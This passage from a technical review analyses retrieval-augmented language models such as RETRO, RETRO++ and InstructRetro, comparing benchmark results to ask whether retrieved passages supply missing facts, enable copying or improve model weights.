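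Other systems already did better than RETRO. *Leveraging Passage Retrieval with Generative Models for Open Domain Question Answering* (Izacard and Grave, 2020) introduced Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), which encodes each passage together with the question and then decodes from all of the passages at once. Its large version scored 51.4 with about a tenth of RETRO's parameters. Borgeaud and colleagues suggest that T5, the model underlying FiD, relies more on its encoder's output than RETRO does. They also found that RETRO, unlike FiD, did not improve with more than 20 passages.

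### RETRO++

Wang and colleagues' largest RETRO model scored 40.9, below the original result and only 4.8 points above their closed-book GPT. They attribute the lower score to training on 330 billion tokens instead of 600 billion. However, Borgeaud and colleagues trained their models on about 419 billion tokens, and 600 billion is the size of the datastore they used in training. Less training text should also hurt a model without retrieval, yet Wang and colleagues' closed-book GPT scored 5.7 points higher than its DeepMind counterpart.

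RETRO sends all the retrieved passages to the encoder. Wang and colleagues then made a variant, RETRO++, that puts the best passage in the decoder's input, before the question, and sends only the rest to the encoder. The decoder can then use the best passage in the self-attention of all 40 layers, rather than only in the layers with cross-attention, where it uses the encoded passages.

The comparison also includes an ordinary GPT model fine-tuned with the best passage in its prompt. The table shows exact-match scores after fine-tuning, with FiD for reference.

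| System | Where the retrieved text goes | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, closed-book | No retrieved text | 36.1 | 45.1 |
| RETRO | Encoder | 40.9 | 59.9 |
| GPT with retrieval | Prompt (best passage only) | 50.9 | 60.9 |
| RETRO++ | Best passage in decoder, rest in encoder | 54.1 | 66.7 |
| FiD (large) | Encoder | 51.4 | 67.6 |

Moving one passage into the decoder raised RETRO's score by 13.2 points on Natural Questions and 6.8 on TriviaQA. Without that change, RETRO scored 10 points lower on Natural Questions and 1 point lower on TriviaQA than GPT with a single passage in its prompt. Even after RETRO's pretraining, cross-attention was evidently a less effective way to use evidence than putting it in the prompt.

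### The home-security question

Wang and colleagues use the question "who invented the first home video security system" to show why RETRO++ does better than GPT with retrieval. The first passage DPR retrieves shares the words "first home video" with the question but is about Sanders Associates, a defence contractor in New Hampshire where an engineer developed the first home video game console. The second passage, from an article on security alarms, attributes the 1969 patent for a video home security system to Marie Brown. The third, from the article on Marie Van Brittan Brown, credits her and her husband Albert with originating the home security system.

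GPT had only the first passage and answered "sanders associates". RETRO++ had that passage in its decoder and the others in its encoder, and correctly answered "marie van brittan brown". It was therefore able to use the better evidence in its encoder despite the misleading passage. But GPT did not have that evidence, so the example cannot show that pretraining with retrieval makes a model better at using the same text.

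### Two parts of the gain

The total gain of RETRO++ over closed-book GPT on Natural Questions splits into two parts:

54.1 − 36.1 = (50.9 − 36.1) + (54.1 − 50.9) = 14.8 + 3.2 = 18.0

On Natural Questions, adding a retrieved passage raises the score by 14.8 points, and replacing GPT with RETRO++ adds another 3.2. On TriviaQA, the corresponding gains are 15.8 and 5.8 points. The passage thus accounts for 82% of the total gain on Natural Questions and 73% on TriviaQA.

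Wang and colleagues credit the smaller part to pretraining with retrieval. It exceeds the sampling margin on both sets, which is about 2.3 points for Natural Questions and 1.3 for TriviaQA, and they report that RETRO++ was ahead at every model size they compared. But RETRO++ also has more parameters than GPT (9.5 billion versus 8.3 billion) and receives more passages. In the development tests by Karpukhin and colleagues, the share of questions with an answer in the retrieved text rose from 65.8% with five passages to 78.0% with twenty. The extra passages could therefore explain the whole 3.2 points if RETRO++ found the answer in a later passage for even a small fraction of the questions.

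The difference was smaller when neither model had fine-tuning on the questions. With retrieved passages, GPT scored 24.43 on Natural Questions and RETRO++ scored 25.93. The gain of 1.5 points amounts to about 54 questions out of 3,610 and is within the sampling margin of 2 points. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on many kinds of requests and suitable replies, raised the scores to 29.75 and 31.16. It helped both models by more than 5 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged. (Wang and colleagues later instruction-tuned a RETRO model with 48 billion parameters.)

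All four scores are below the 36.1 that GPT achieved closed-book after fine-tuning. Zero-shot scores are low partly because a model without fine-tuning may find the fact in the passage but give it in a long sentence, which gets no credit under exact match.

### When both models get the same passages

Ficek, Zeng and Kuchaiev (2024), in *GPT vs RETRO*, made a fairer comparison in one respect by giving both kinds of model the same five passages. GPT received them in its prompt and RETRO through cross-attention.

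They scored the answers by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "Marie Van Brittan Brown" and the model answers "Marie Brown". Both words are in the reference, so precision is 1, and they are half of the reference, so recall is 0.5. F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67, whereas exact match would be 0.

The largest GPT model had 43 billion parameters, and the largest RETRO model had 48 billion. The tuned versions in this table used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

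| Test | GPT | RETRO | RETRO's gain in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, zero-shot | 27.0 | 33.5 | +6.5 |
| Natural Questions, tuned | 49.2 | 44.5 | −4.7 |
| TriviaQA, zero-shot | 44.7 | 62.9 | +18.2 |
| TriviaQA, tuned | 81.9 | 74.9 | −7.0 |

At all five model sizes, RETRO scored higher than GPT in the zero-shot setting but lower after tuning. Ficek and colleagues attribute the zero-shot result to RETRO's training in extracting information from retrieved text. They suggest that GPT, without that training, had more room to improve. This could explain why GPT gained more from tuning, but not why it finished ahead. A more likely reason is that GPT can use the passages in every layer, which would also explain why RETRO improved so much when Wang and colleagues moved one passage into its decoder. Ficek and colleagues did not test RETRO++, so pretraining with retrieval might still help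 a model that also had the passages in its prompt.

Format may also explain part of the zero-shot advantage. In one example, the smallest RETRO model's zero-shot answer was correct but not in the expected form, and LoRA fixed the form. With another tuning method, the model wrongly answered "1947", the first date in the retrieved text.

### Factual accuracy in free text

A model can also lack facts when it writes freely, without a question to answer. Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, built a test called FactualityPrompts for this. The model continues a sentence that is either true ("One of lung cancer's symptoms is shortness of breath") or false ("Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol"). Two measures then compare the continuation with Wikipedia:

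- Named-entity error = names and similar items absent from the relevant Wikipedia article / all such items in the text
- Entailment ratio = continuations that follow from a Wikipedia sentence / all continuations

A separate language model judges whether a continuation follows. Both measures are rough because they penalize a true statement if the chosen article or sentence doesn't support it. On 200 continuations, they correlated well with the judgments of one of the researchers (−0.77 for named-entity error and 0.81 for entailment), but only moderately with a majority vote that included two crowd workers (−0.46 and 0.47).

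Wang and colleagues ran the test on GPT with 1.3 billion parameters and RETRO with 1.5 billion. RETRO searched Wikipedia after every 64 tokens. Each cell gives GPT's result first, then RETRO's.

| Prompt | How the model picks tokens | Named-entity error (lower is better) | Entailment ratio (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Always the most probable | 39.9% → 37.4% | 12.9% → 16.7% |
| False | Always the most probable | 45.0% → 42.5% | 8.8% → 10.9% |
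| True | At random among probable tokens | 52.4% → 52.1% | 2.9% → 3.1% |
| False | At random among probable tokens | 56.8% → 56.8% | 2.0% → 2.1% |

Retrieval improved RETRO's accuracy when the model always chose the most probable token. When it sampled tokens at random, the improvement almost disappeared, although Wang and colleagues call it significant in both cases. One possible reason is that retrieved text can make the right name more probable, but random sampling will still often pick another.

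Even the larger improvements are small compared with the effect of model size. With true prompts and the most probable token chosen at each step, Lee and colleagues found that an ordinary model with 8.3 billion parameters had an error of 28.1% and an entailment ratio of 22.8%. RETRO reduced error by about a fifth as much as the larger model did, and raised entailment by a little under two-fifths as much. The test also favored RETRO, because its datastore and the standard of truth were both Wikipedia.

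### Popular misconceptions

RETRO gained even less on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote to elicit common false beliefs. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, for example, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. For more than half of the questions, Lin and colleagues tested candidates on GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently answered correctly.

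Wang and colleagues used the multiple-choice version. When the prompt began with several example questions and answers, GPT chose the true answer 22.2% of the time and RETRO 23.9%. The difference of 1.7 points is about 14 questions, well within the sampling margin of 4 points. With only the question in the prompt, GPT scored 23.4% and RETRO 24.8%. The share of probability assigned to true answers was higher for RETRO by half a point or less in both formats.

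They attribute the small gain to the kinds of questions in the set. Retrieval can't help much with "Are all dogs dogs?", which is a matter of logic, or with "Are you an artificial intelligence?", where the answer depends on who is answering.

This explanation doesn't cover the question about knuckles, which a good medical article could settle. That question may be difficult because the training text repeats the false belief more often than the correction. Lin and colleagues found that larger models were generally less truthful on these questions, the opposite of what we would expect if the main problem were too little stored knowledge. Retrieval from the same text could return the false belief too. However, restricting RETRO's datastore to Wikipedia, which should contain fewer such errors, gave 24.2% instead of 24.8%, and using DPR to search Wikipedia gave 24.5%. These scores differ by five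 questions at most, too few to show whether the choice of datastore matters.

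## What the retrieved text contributes

Retrieval could raise a score in three ways. The model may copy words from a passage that overlaps with the text it has to predict. It may take a fact from a passage that states it in other words. Or training with retrieval may improve the model's weights, so that it does better whatever the passages contain. The missing-fact hypothesis concerns the second way, but it also covers copying when the copied word is the missing fact.

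RETRO can run with its cross-attention layers switched off, so its gain over an ordinary model splits into two parts. With S for the score,

S(on) − S(baseline) = [S(on) − S(off)] + [S(off) − S(baseline)]

The first bracket is the effect of the retrieved text at test time, and the second is the effect of having trained with it. Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO with retrieval off predicts ordinary text about as well as the baseline, so the second bracket is close to zero for that task. They also got nearly the full gain by adding new layers to an ordinary model whose original weights were frozen and so could not have improved. Wang and colleagues report no scores with retrieval off for their nine benchmarks, so the split between the two effects is unknown for HellaSwag and BoolQ.

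### Measuring overlap

If a test passage is also in the datastore, RETRO can copy it. To limit this, Borgeaud and colleagues compared documents by their runs of 13 consecutive tokens and removed training documents that closely resembled a test document. This catches copies of whole documents, but it can miss a paragraph quoted in a long web page.

They therefore also measured overlap chunk by chunk. For a test chunk C of m tokens, they found the ten nearest neighbours in the training data and the longest run of tokens, of length s, that the chunk shares with any of them. The overlap is

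r(C) = s / m

A chunk's overlap is 0 if it shares nothing with its neighbours and 1 if a neighbour contains all of it. A 64-token chunk whose longest shared run is 16 tokens has an overlap of 0.25.

The filtered bits-per-byte score then counts only chunks whose overlap is at most α:

bpb(α) = Σ ℓ(C) / Σ N(C), summed over chunks with r(C) ≤ α

Here ℓ(C) is the model's total loss on the chunk in bits, and N(C) is the chunk's length in bytes. With α = 1, every chunk counts and the result is the ordinary score. With a small α, the score measures how well the model does on text that is new to it.

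On C4 and WikiText-103, both RETRO and the baseline did better as α, the limit on overlap between test chunks and their neighbours in the training data, rose. The baseline improved because an ordinary model also memorises some of its training text. RETRO improved more steeply, but it was still ahead at the strictest limit, α = 0.125, where chunks share at most about 8 contiguous tokens with their neighbours. Borgeaud and colleagues conclude that leaked test text explains only "a modest fraction" of the gains, and that RETRO can generalise from what it retrieves.

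The overlap measure counts only the longest run of tokens that a chunk shares with a neighbour, so it can understate how much text they have in common. A 64-token chunk could consist almost entirely of nine seven-token phrases from one neighbour, in a different order, and still have an overlap of 7/64, or 0.11. Many names and technical terms are shorter than eight tokens, so a chunk can also share these with a neighbour and have a low overlap. The measure uses the neighbours of the test chunk itself, whereas RETRO predicts a chunk from the neighbours of the preceding one. It therefore shows whether similar text exists in the training data, but not whether the model had that text when it made its predictions.

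### Which tokens become easier to predict

Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, avoided both problems by examining single tokens and the passages the model received. They trained a RETRO model of about 425 million parameters on an open collection of 52 billion tokens. They then sorted each test token by n, the number of consecutive tokens, ending with that token, that also appear together in a retrieved passage.

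Suppose a retrieved passage contains "the tunnel was completed in 1932" and the test text reads "the tunnel opened in 1932". If each word is a token, "opened" has n = 0 because it isn't in the passage, "in" has n = 1, and "1932" has n = 2 because the passage contains "in 1932".

For each token they calculated how much retrieval reduced the loss:

ΔL = L(off) − L(on)

Among tokens with n = 0, the improvements and losses nearly cancelled out, and retrieval was slightly harmful overall. Every group with n of 1 or more had a net improvement, and once n reached 3, hardly any token became harder to predict. Norlund and colleagues conclude that RETRO's gains come "almost exclusively" from copying. They had less data and a smaller model than DeepMind, but they examined much more closely where the gains occur.

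The result is strong evidence that RETRO seldom uses a passage to work out a word that the passage doesn't contain, but weaker evidence against the missing-fact hypothesis. In the example, the passage states the tunnel's date in different words, and the model uses it to predict "1932". Norlund and colleagues count this as overlap, even though the model is using a retrieved fact. To separate facts from other copying, they would need to sort the overlapping names and numbers from the ordinary words, which they did not do.

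Shared words also predict which chunks benefit. Doostmohammadi and colleagues compared each chunk's drop in perplexity with the number of tokens it shared with the retrieved text, and with the similarity of their embeddings. The correlation was 0.415 for shared tokens and 0.134 for embeddings. Squaring these figures shows that shared tokens account for about 17% of the variation and embeddings for about 2%, so most of it has some other source.

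This finding led them to try the BM25 search described earlier, which lowered RETRO's perplexity further than the embedding search did. A less compute-intensive version, which used BM25 only to reorder the 1,000 passages nearest by embedding, achieved about a fifth of that improvement. Neither result shows whether the gain comes from copying text or from using facts, because a search for the same words also tends to find passages about the same people and places.

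Overlap seems to matter during training as well. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann trained RETRO models under ten different caps on the number of tokens a neighbour could share with the query chunk, then tested them all with unrestricted neighbours. After 4,000 steps, perplexity was about the same for every cap up to 32 tokens and fell quickly above that. On Natural Questions, the models trained under low caps also scored lower, even though every model received the same passages. Apparently a model first learns to use its neighbours from cases where they closely match its input, and can then use them to answer questions. However, the models trained under low caps also had fewer passages to learn from, because blank vectors filled the empty places when too few neighbours qualified.

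In another experiment, they replaced a quarter of the retrieved chunks with paraphrases of the query chunk, written by a LLaMA 3 model. Training then needed about 40% less data to reach its best perplexity. Paraphrases of text the model has just processed add no new facts, so they probably helped by making it easier for the new layers to learn how neighbours relate to the input.

### Why the gain differs between texts

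If retrieval mainly improved the weights, it should help about equally with every kind of text. Borgeaud and colleagues found very large differences, even for a single model. On WikiText-103, whose test articles come from Wikipedia, they changed only the datastore:

| Datastore | Tokens | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 0 | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 billion | 20.33 |
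| 10% of MassiveText | 179 billion | 14.95 |
| C4 | 174 billion | 10.23 |
| All of MassiveText | 1,792 billion | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 3.92 corresponds to a typical probability of about 26% for the correct token, compared with 4% for the ordinary model. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute this difference partly to copies of test text that their filter missed. The datastore's contents matter as much as its size. Wikipedia was more useful than a MassiveText sample more than four times its size, and C4 was more useful than a MassiveText sample of about the same size.

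RETRO gained little on Curation Corpus, where the model receives an article and has to predict its summary. The summary contains only information from the article, and the summaries are not in the datastore, so RETRO had no missing facts to find and no summary to copy. A small gain is therefore expected if retrieval helps by supplying facts or text to copy, whereas a general improvement in the weights should have produced a larger one.

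RETRO did no better than its baseline on the mathematics problems and the Ubuntu operating system support chats in the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. Borgeaud and colleagues suspect that the retrieved passages were not helpful. This would be unsurprising for mathematics, where a retrieved problem that differs only in its numbers has a different answer.

The results of Norlund and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the missing-fact hypothesis. Retrieval reduced the loss by 42% on GitHub code but by only 3% on Wikipedia, although Wikipedia contains far more facts of the relevant kind. Code files often repeat the same licence notices and standard functions, so there is a lot to copy. The datastore in this study was also only about 2.5% the size of DeepMind's, and probably had few other passages on the subject of a given Wikipedia article.

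The best evidence that RETRO does more than copy leaked text comes from Wikipedia articles added or heavily edited in September 2021, months after DeepMind collected the datastore. Borgeaud and colleagues removed new articles that strongly overlapped with the training data, and RETRO still beat the baseline at every model size. New articles can still include old facts and familiar phrases, so the result rules out copies of the test articles as the source of the gain, but not shorter overlaps.

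### Pasting text into an ordinary model's prompt

A passage can supply a fact only if the model uses it properly. Ordinary GPT models didn't in the HellaSwag test mentioned earlier, in which Wang and colleagues put the top passage from RETRO's search before the prompt.

| GPT parameters | HellaSwag without the passage | With the passage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 31.3% | 24.5% | −6.8 |
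| 357M | 43.2% | 25.2% | −18.0 |
| 1.3B | 56.7% | 24.2% | −32.5 |
| 8.3B | 72.3% | 24.1% | −48.2 |

With the passage added to the prompt, all four GPT models did about as well as guessing, whereas RETRO, with neighbours from the same search, scored up to 70.6%. Wang and colleagues suspect that noisy passages distracted GPT. If so, RETRO may have learned during pretraining when to ignore its neighbours. The models also receive the text differently, since RETRO reads its neighbours through cross-attention, which leaves the prompt unchanged.

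But distraction alone does not easily explain scores this low. Chizhov and colleagues found that a billion-parameter model can score well above chance from the wording of the endings alone, so the larger GPT models should have done so too, even if they failed to use the description. The passage must also have disrupted the comparison between the endings, perhaps because of how it was joined to the prompt, though an error in the test is also possible.

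Training with retrieval is not always necessary. Ram and colleagues' method works with unchanged models, and Wang and colleagues' own GPT answered about a quarter of Natural Questions correctly with retrieved text and no fine-tuning, as measured by exact match, which guesses rarely satisfy. Ordinary models can evidently use pasted text when it is relevant and the format suits them, but they may lack protection against passages that don't help.

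### Retrieving text from the model's own training data

Retrieval can help even when the datastore contains only text that the model has trained on, which was also true of the RETRO comparison. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier* (Fang, Voice and colleagues, 2025) studied this case with five ordinary models of up to 77.8 billion parameters. The datastore used the same collections as the training text, including web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and mathematics. For each question, an embedding search found 100 documents, a second model reranked them by relevance, and the best ones went into the prompt.

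On MMLU, a four-option test covering many academic subjects, retrieval helped at every size:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4B | 147B | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6B | 252B | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3B | 503B | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8B | 786B | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8B | 1,573B | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

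The compute multiplier shows how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match the score with retrieval. To estimate it, Fang and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores without retrieval, where x is the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining:

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.6907 / (1 + exp(−0.7968 × log₁₀(x / (2.48 × 10²²))))

The curve starts at 25%, the score for guessing, and levels off at 94%, the estimated highest achievable score. The smallest model used 5.64 × 10²¹ operations and scored 60.6% with retrieval. The curve reaches that score at 2.98 × 10²² operations, 5.3 times as many. The average ratio for the five models is 4.9. These figures count only pretraining, so they leave out the computation for the search and the longer prompts.

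The full datastore also contained some text that the smaller models had not trained on, so Fang and colleagues tested the smallest model with its own training text as the datastore. It scored 58.6%. Text the model had already trained on therefore accounted for 9.9 of the 11.9 points that the full datastore added. This share, 83%, is within the 72 to 92% range that Singh and colleagues found with a perplexity measure.

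Copying probably doesn't explain the MMLU gains. The model has to choose among four options, so continuing a retrieved passage doesn't produce an answer unless the passage includes the test question. Some passages did include test questions. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of MMLU and 32.0% of Math-500, a set of mathematics problems, in the training text. When they removed every retrieved document that shared a run of 16 tokens with an MMLU question, the gain hardly changed. A similar filter with runs of 26 tokens reduced the gain on Math-500, but it remained substantial. Reworded copies of the questions could still have passed either filter.

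SimpleQA provides the clearest evidence that retrieval supplies facts. It consists of short factual questions, and Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answered only 1.5% of them correctly without retrieval. With retrieval and reranking it answered 74.0%. Fang and colleagues then varied the datastore while keeping the model and questions the same:

| Datastore | SimpleQA score |
|---|---|
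| Standard copy of Wikipedia, November 2023 | 55.4% |
| Another public copy, June 2025 | 59.1% |
| Their own copy, June 2025 | 69.0% |
| Their own copy plus their other training text | 73.7% |
| Their own copy plus the other pages cited as sources for the answers | 85.2% |

The public copies often leave out lists, tables and information boxes, which the researchers' own copy keeps. Scores rose when the datastore contained more of the relevant facts, which is what the missing-fact hypothesis predicts.

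The results by subject fit the hypothesis less well. The average compute multiplier was 6.2 for science, technology and mathematics, 3.5 for social sciences and 2.5 for the humanities, although retrieval should be most useful where questions depend on recall. Fang and colleagues suggest that technical knowledge may be harder to learn in pretraining, or that the longer prompt lets the model do more processing. The source of the text also mattered more in some subjects than in others. For the smallest model, the full datastore added 21.1 points in medical genetics, and a random sample the size of the model's training text added 19.5. In high school physics the gains were 16.9 and 5.7, so most of the improvement depended on text outside the sample, perhaps worked problems similar to those in the test.

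Unhelpful passages did much less damage on MMLU than on HellaSwag. Adding retrieval changed 28.1% of the smallest model's answers, whereas moving to the next larger model changed 39.7%. Fang and colleagues infer that when retrieval fails to help, the model has usually ignored the passages rather than been misled by them.

### Removing RETRO's encoder

*InstructRetro* provides the main support for the idea that training with retrieval improves the model's weights. Wang and colleagues converted a GPT model into a RETRO model with 48 billion parameters, then instruction-tuned it with the neighbour encoder switched off, because a search of the pretraining text could have returned poor neighbours for the instructions. They tested the tuned model with the encoder on and off.

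In both tests, the prompt included the relevant passages. For Natural Questions and TriviaQA these were five retrieved passages, and for the other benchmarks they were the texts supplied with the questions. Switching off the encoder therefore removed RETRO's separate pathway for retrieved text, but the model still had the text in its prompt. The first two rows of the table give exact-match scores, and the rest give F1 scores.

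| Benchmark | GPT | RETRO, encoder off | RETRO, encoder on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| TriviaQA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 77.8 |
| NewsQA | 52.4 | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 72.4 | 77.1 | 76.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 74.8 |
| Quoref | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.1 |
| NarrativeQA | 53.9 | 60.0 | 59.8 |
| DROP | 51.8 | 54.8 | 54.6 |

RETRO did slightly better on all eight benchmarks without its encoder. On Natural Questions, for example, the encoder lowered the score by 0.3 points, while the other changes from training with retrieval raised it by 1.9. Instruction tuning had prepared the model to work without the encoder, so these results do not show that the encoder is useless.

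Extra training text cannot account for RETRO's lead. The conversion included another 100 billion tokens of training, but Wang and colleagues also continued training the GPT model in the table on the same tokens, with the same schedule, and gave it the same instruction tuning.

The extra stage also took more GPU time for RETRO, although the difference was only 2.6% of the total for pretraining. RETRO processed two neighbours for every chunk, which gave it more exposure to the training text. Each result comes from a single training run.

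Training with irrelevant neighbours would show whether the passages have to be useful or whether any added text has the same effect. *Latent learning* (2025) reports such a control on a small benchmark about reversing learned relations. On the key tests, irrelevant documents produced none of the benefit that relevant documents had. But the documents were irrelevant in both training and testing, so the result does not show whether useful documents in training alone would be enough.

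Without its encoder, RETRO beat GPT by an average of 4.7 points on the six benchmarks that supply a text, but by only about 1 point on the two that require retrieval to find the answer. It also did better on three summarisation benchmarks, though most of that improvement came from one set of government reports. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining with retrieval teaches a model to better use information in its context. This would also explain why DeepMind's RETRO was no better than its baseline with retrieval off, since it then had no passages to use.

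In the nine-benchmark comparison, the largest RETRO model scored 3.4 points above the baseline on BoolQ but 1.1 points below it on RACE. The BoolQ passage was very probably in the prompt, so better reading comprehension could explain the gain, but it should then also have raised the score on RACE, which tests reading in much the same way.

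## How the gain changes with model size and training

Some studies have found that small models gain more from retrieval than large ones, some have found the opposite, and others have found no change with size. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since retrieval can make the right answer more probable without making it the model's output. If retrieval helps by supplying missing facts, small models should gain more because they lack more facts, but they are also worse at using the retrieved text.

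### From stored facts to the size of the gain

The argument runs as follows:

1. A small model stores fewer facts in its parameters than a large one.
2. Retrieval supplies facts that a model lacks.
3. Small models should therefore gain more from retrieval, chiefly on knowledge-intensive tasks.

The conclusion needs a further assumption, that models of every size are equally good at using a retrieved passage. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, gives a formula that shows why this matters. Let k be the share of questions a model answers correctly without retrieval, g the share of the remaining questions that retrieval corrects, and h the share of its correct answers that retrieval spoils. The gain in accuracy is then

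gain = (1 − k) × g − k × h

Suppose that g is 0.3 and h is 0.1 at every size. A small model with k = 0.2 gains 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 22 percentage points, and a large model with k = 0.6 gains 6. But if the small model reads retrieved text poorly and its g is 0.05, it gains 2 points, less than the large one. So the model that is missing more facts doesn't always gain more from retrieval.

### Larger models mostly add popular facts

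Closed-book tests by Roberts and colleagues showed that larger models store more facts overall. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) asked which facts the larger models add. They used Wikidata entries, such as a film and its director, to build PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. They measured each subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

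Larger models did much better than smaller ones on questions about popular subjects, but hardly better on questions about obscure ones. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found a stronger effect of size because their questions were mostly about popular subjects, as those in Natural Questions are.

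Retrieval helped most with obscure subjects. With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on the 4,000 least popular questions than GPT-3 did without retrieval. On popular subjects, GPT-3 did as well or better without retrieval. Over the whole set, retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and made 10% wrong that had been right, a net gain of 7 points. In the formula, k was 0.34, g was 0.26 and h was 0.29. Poor search results caused most of the harm, since the retrieved paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected but only 14% of those it made wrong.

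They then tried searching only when the popularity of the question's subject fell below a threshold. GPT-3 improved, and with one search method it used retrieval for only 40% of the questions. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters improved much less, because at the best threshold they searched for almost every question.

The way the gain changes with size should therefore depend on the facts a benchmark asks for. If they are popular, a larger model will need retrieval less often. If they are obscure, it may need retrieval almost as much as a small one. (Page views are only a rough guide to how often a subject appears in training text, and models can guess some answers, such as a person's country, from the name alone.)

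### RETRO's gain at different sizes

Borgeaud and colleagues compared RETRO with ordinary models at four sizes, from about 150 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that RETRO's improvement in predicting text stayed constant across these sizes and was comparable to making an ordinary model about ten times larger. The larger RETRO models also made better use of extra retrieved neighbours. All were trained with two neighbours per chunk, but the smallest improved with up to 10 and the largest with up to 40.

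The 2023 replication by Wang and colleagues gave a different result. The table shows the perplexities they measured on held-out text. The log gain, ln(baseline perplexity) − ln(RETRO perplexity), is the reduction in average loss per token. The last column gives an estimate, interpolated between the baselines, of how many times more parameters an ordinary model would need to match RETRO.

| RETRO parameters | Baseline perplexity | RETRO perplexity | Log gain | Equivalent increase in parameters |
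|---|---|---|---|---|
| 148M | 17.76 | 12.99 | 0.31 | 3.0 times |
| 410M | 13.18 | 10.06 | 0.27 | 4.0 times |
| 1.5B | 10.18 | 8.10 | 0.23 | 5.1 times |
| 9.5B | 7.86 | 6.72 | 0.16 | no larger baseline |

The log gain from retrieval halves from the smallest size to the largest. Retrieval makes the correct token about 1.37 times as probable on average at the smallest size, and about 1.17 times at the largest. Yet the increase in parameters needed to match this gain grows over the three sizes for which it can be estimated, because adding parameters also helps less as models grow. Doubling the parameters lowered the log perplexity by about 0.20 between the two smallest baselines, but by only 0.10 between the two largest.

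The decline in log gain does not hold for every RETRO model either. For *InstructRetro*, Wang and colleagues trained ordinary models with between 823 million and 43 billion parameters on another 100 billion tokens, with and without retrieval. The models with retrieval matched the perplexity of ordinary models four times their size, and the gap did not shrink between 8 billion and 48 billion parameters. Their datastore held 1.2 trillion tokens, almost four times as many as in the earlier replication, and they learned to use retrieval only at the end of training. Either difference might explain the steadier gain, but nobody has tested them separately.

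All these comparisons also change model size and training tokens per parameter together. In the 2023 replication, Wang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same 330 billion tokens, so the smallest baseline had about 2,600 tokens per parameter and the largest about 40. Greater size and less training per parameter could affect the gain from retrieval in opposite directions.

Retrieval also reduced repetition, and this benefit showed no clear relation to model size. Wang and colleagues had the models continue 5,000 prompts and counted the texts that ended by repeating a phrase at least three times. RETRO reduced the share of such texts by 21%, 12%, 33% and 20% at the four sizes. Repetition is more a fault of fluency than of knowledge, so the missing-fact argument doesn't apply to it.

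### Weak models with a very large datastore

RETRO's scores come from one unusual design, but *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (Shao, He and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary models with retrieved text in the prompt. Its datastore, MassiveDS, holds 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and other text. Each prompt contained the three best passages, then five worked examples, then the question.

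Shao and colleagues compared two families of open models. The Pythia models have up to 12 billion parameters and were trained on at most 300 billion tokens. The OLMo models have 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but were trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens of better text. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the two families improved similarly as the researchers spent more computation on training and the datastore. They infer that models learn early in training to extract a simple fact from a passage.

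Results differed on MMLU and on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Retrieval helped the OLMo models on both, but the Pythia models stayed near chance with or without it, even at 12 billion parameters. These questions often require a model to apply a fact as well as find it. A model that scores at chance with the relevant passage in its prompt may lack the reasoning skill or may not understand the multiple-choice format, and the scores cannot show which.

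Scores for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters show the same contrast between tasks:

| Benchmark | Without retrieval | With MassiveDS | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 77.0 | +12.9 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | +8.0 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 49.3 | +3.5 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 39.4 | +2.8 |

On the first two benchmarks, this model needed fewer than 100 billion tokens of the datastore to outperform the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without retrieval, but it never caught up on MMLU or MedQA. Retrieval can therefore make up for a larger model's extra facts more easily than for its other advantages.

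Shao and colleagues also found that the perplexity gain shrank considerably but did not vanish when they removed every document that shared eight consecutive words with the text to be predicted. A similar filter made little difference to results on Natural Questions. A perplexity gain that shrinks with model size may therefore reflect less benefit from copying, as well as less need for retrieved facts.

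### Varying size, training and datastore separately

*To Memorize or to Retrieve*, the 2026 study by Singh and colleagues, separates the effects of model size, amount of training text and datastore size, which the other studies mix. They trained models from scratch with 30 million, 136 million, 233 million, 728 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. For each size, they varied the number of training tokens, up to 100 billion, and the size of the datastore, up to 20 billion tokens. The training text and datastore came from the same collection of web pages but did not overlap in the main experiment. Each larger datastore contained all the text in the smaller ones.

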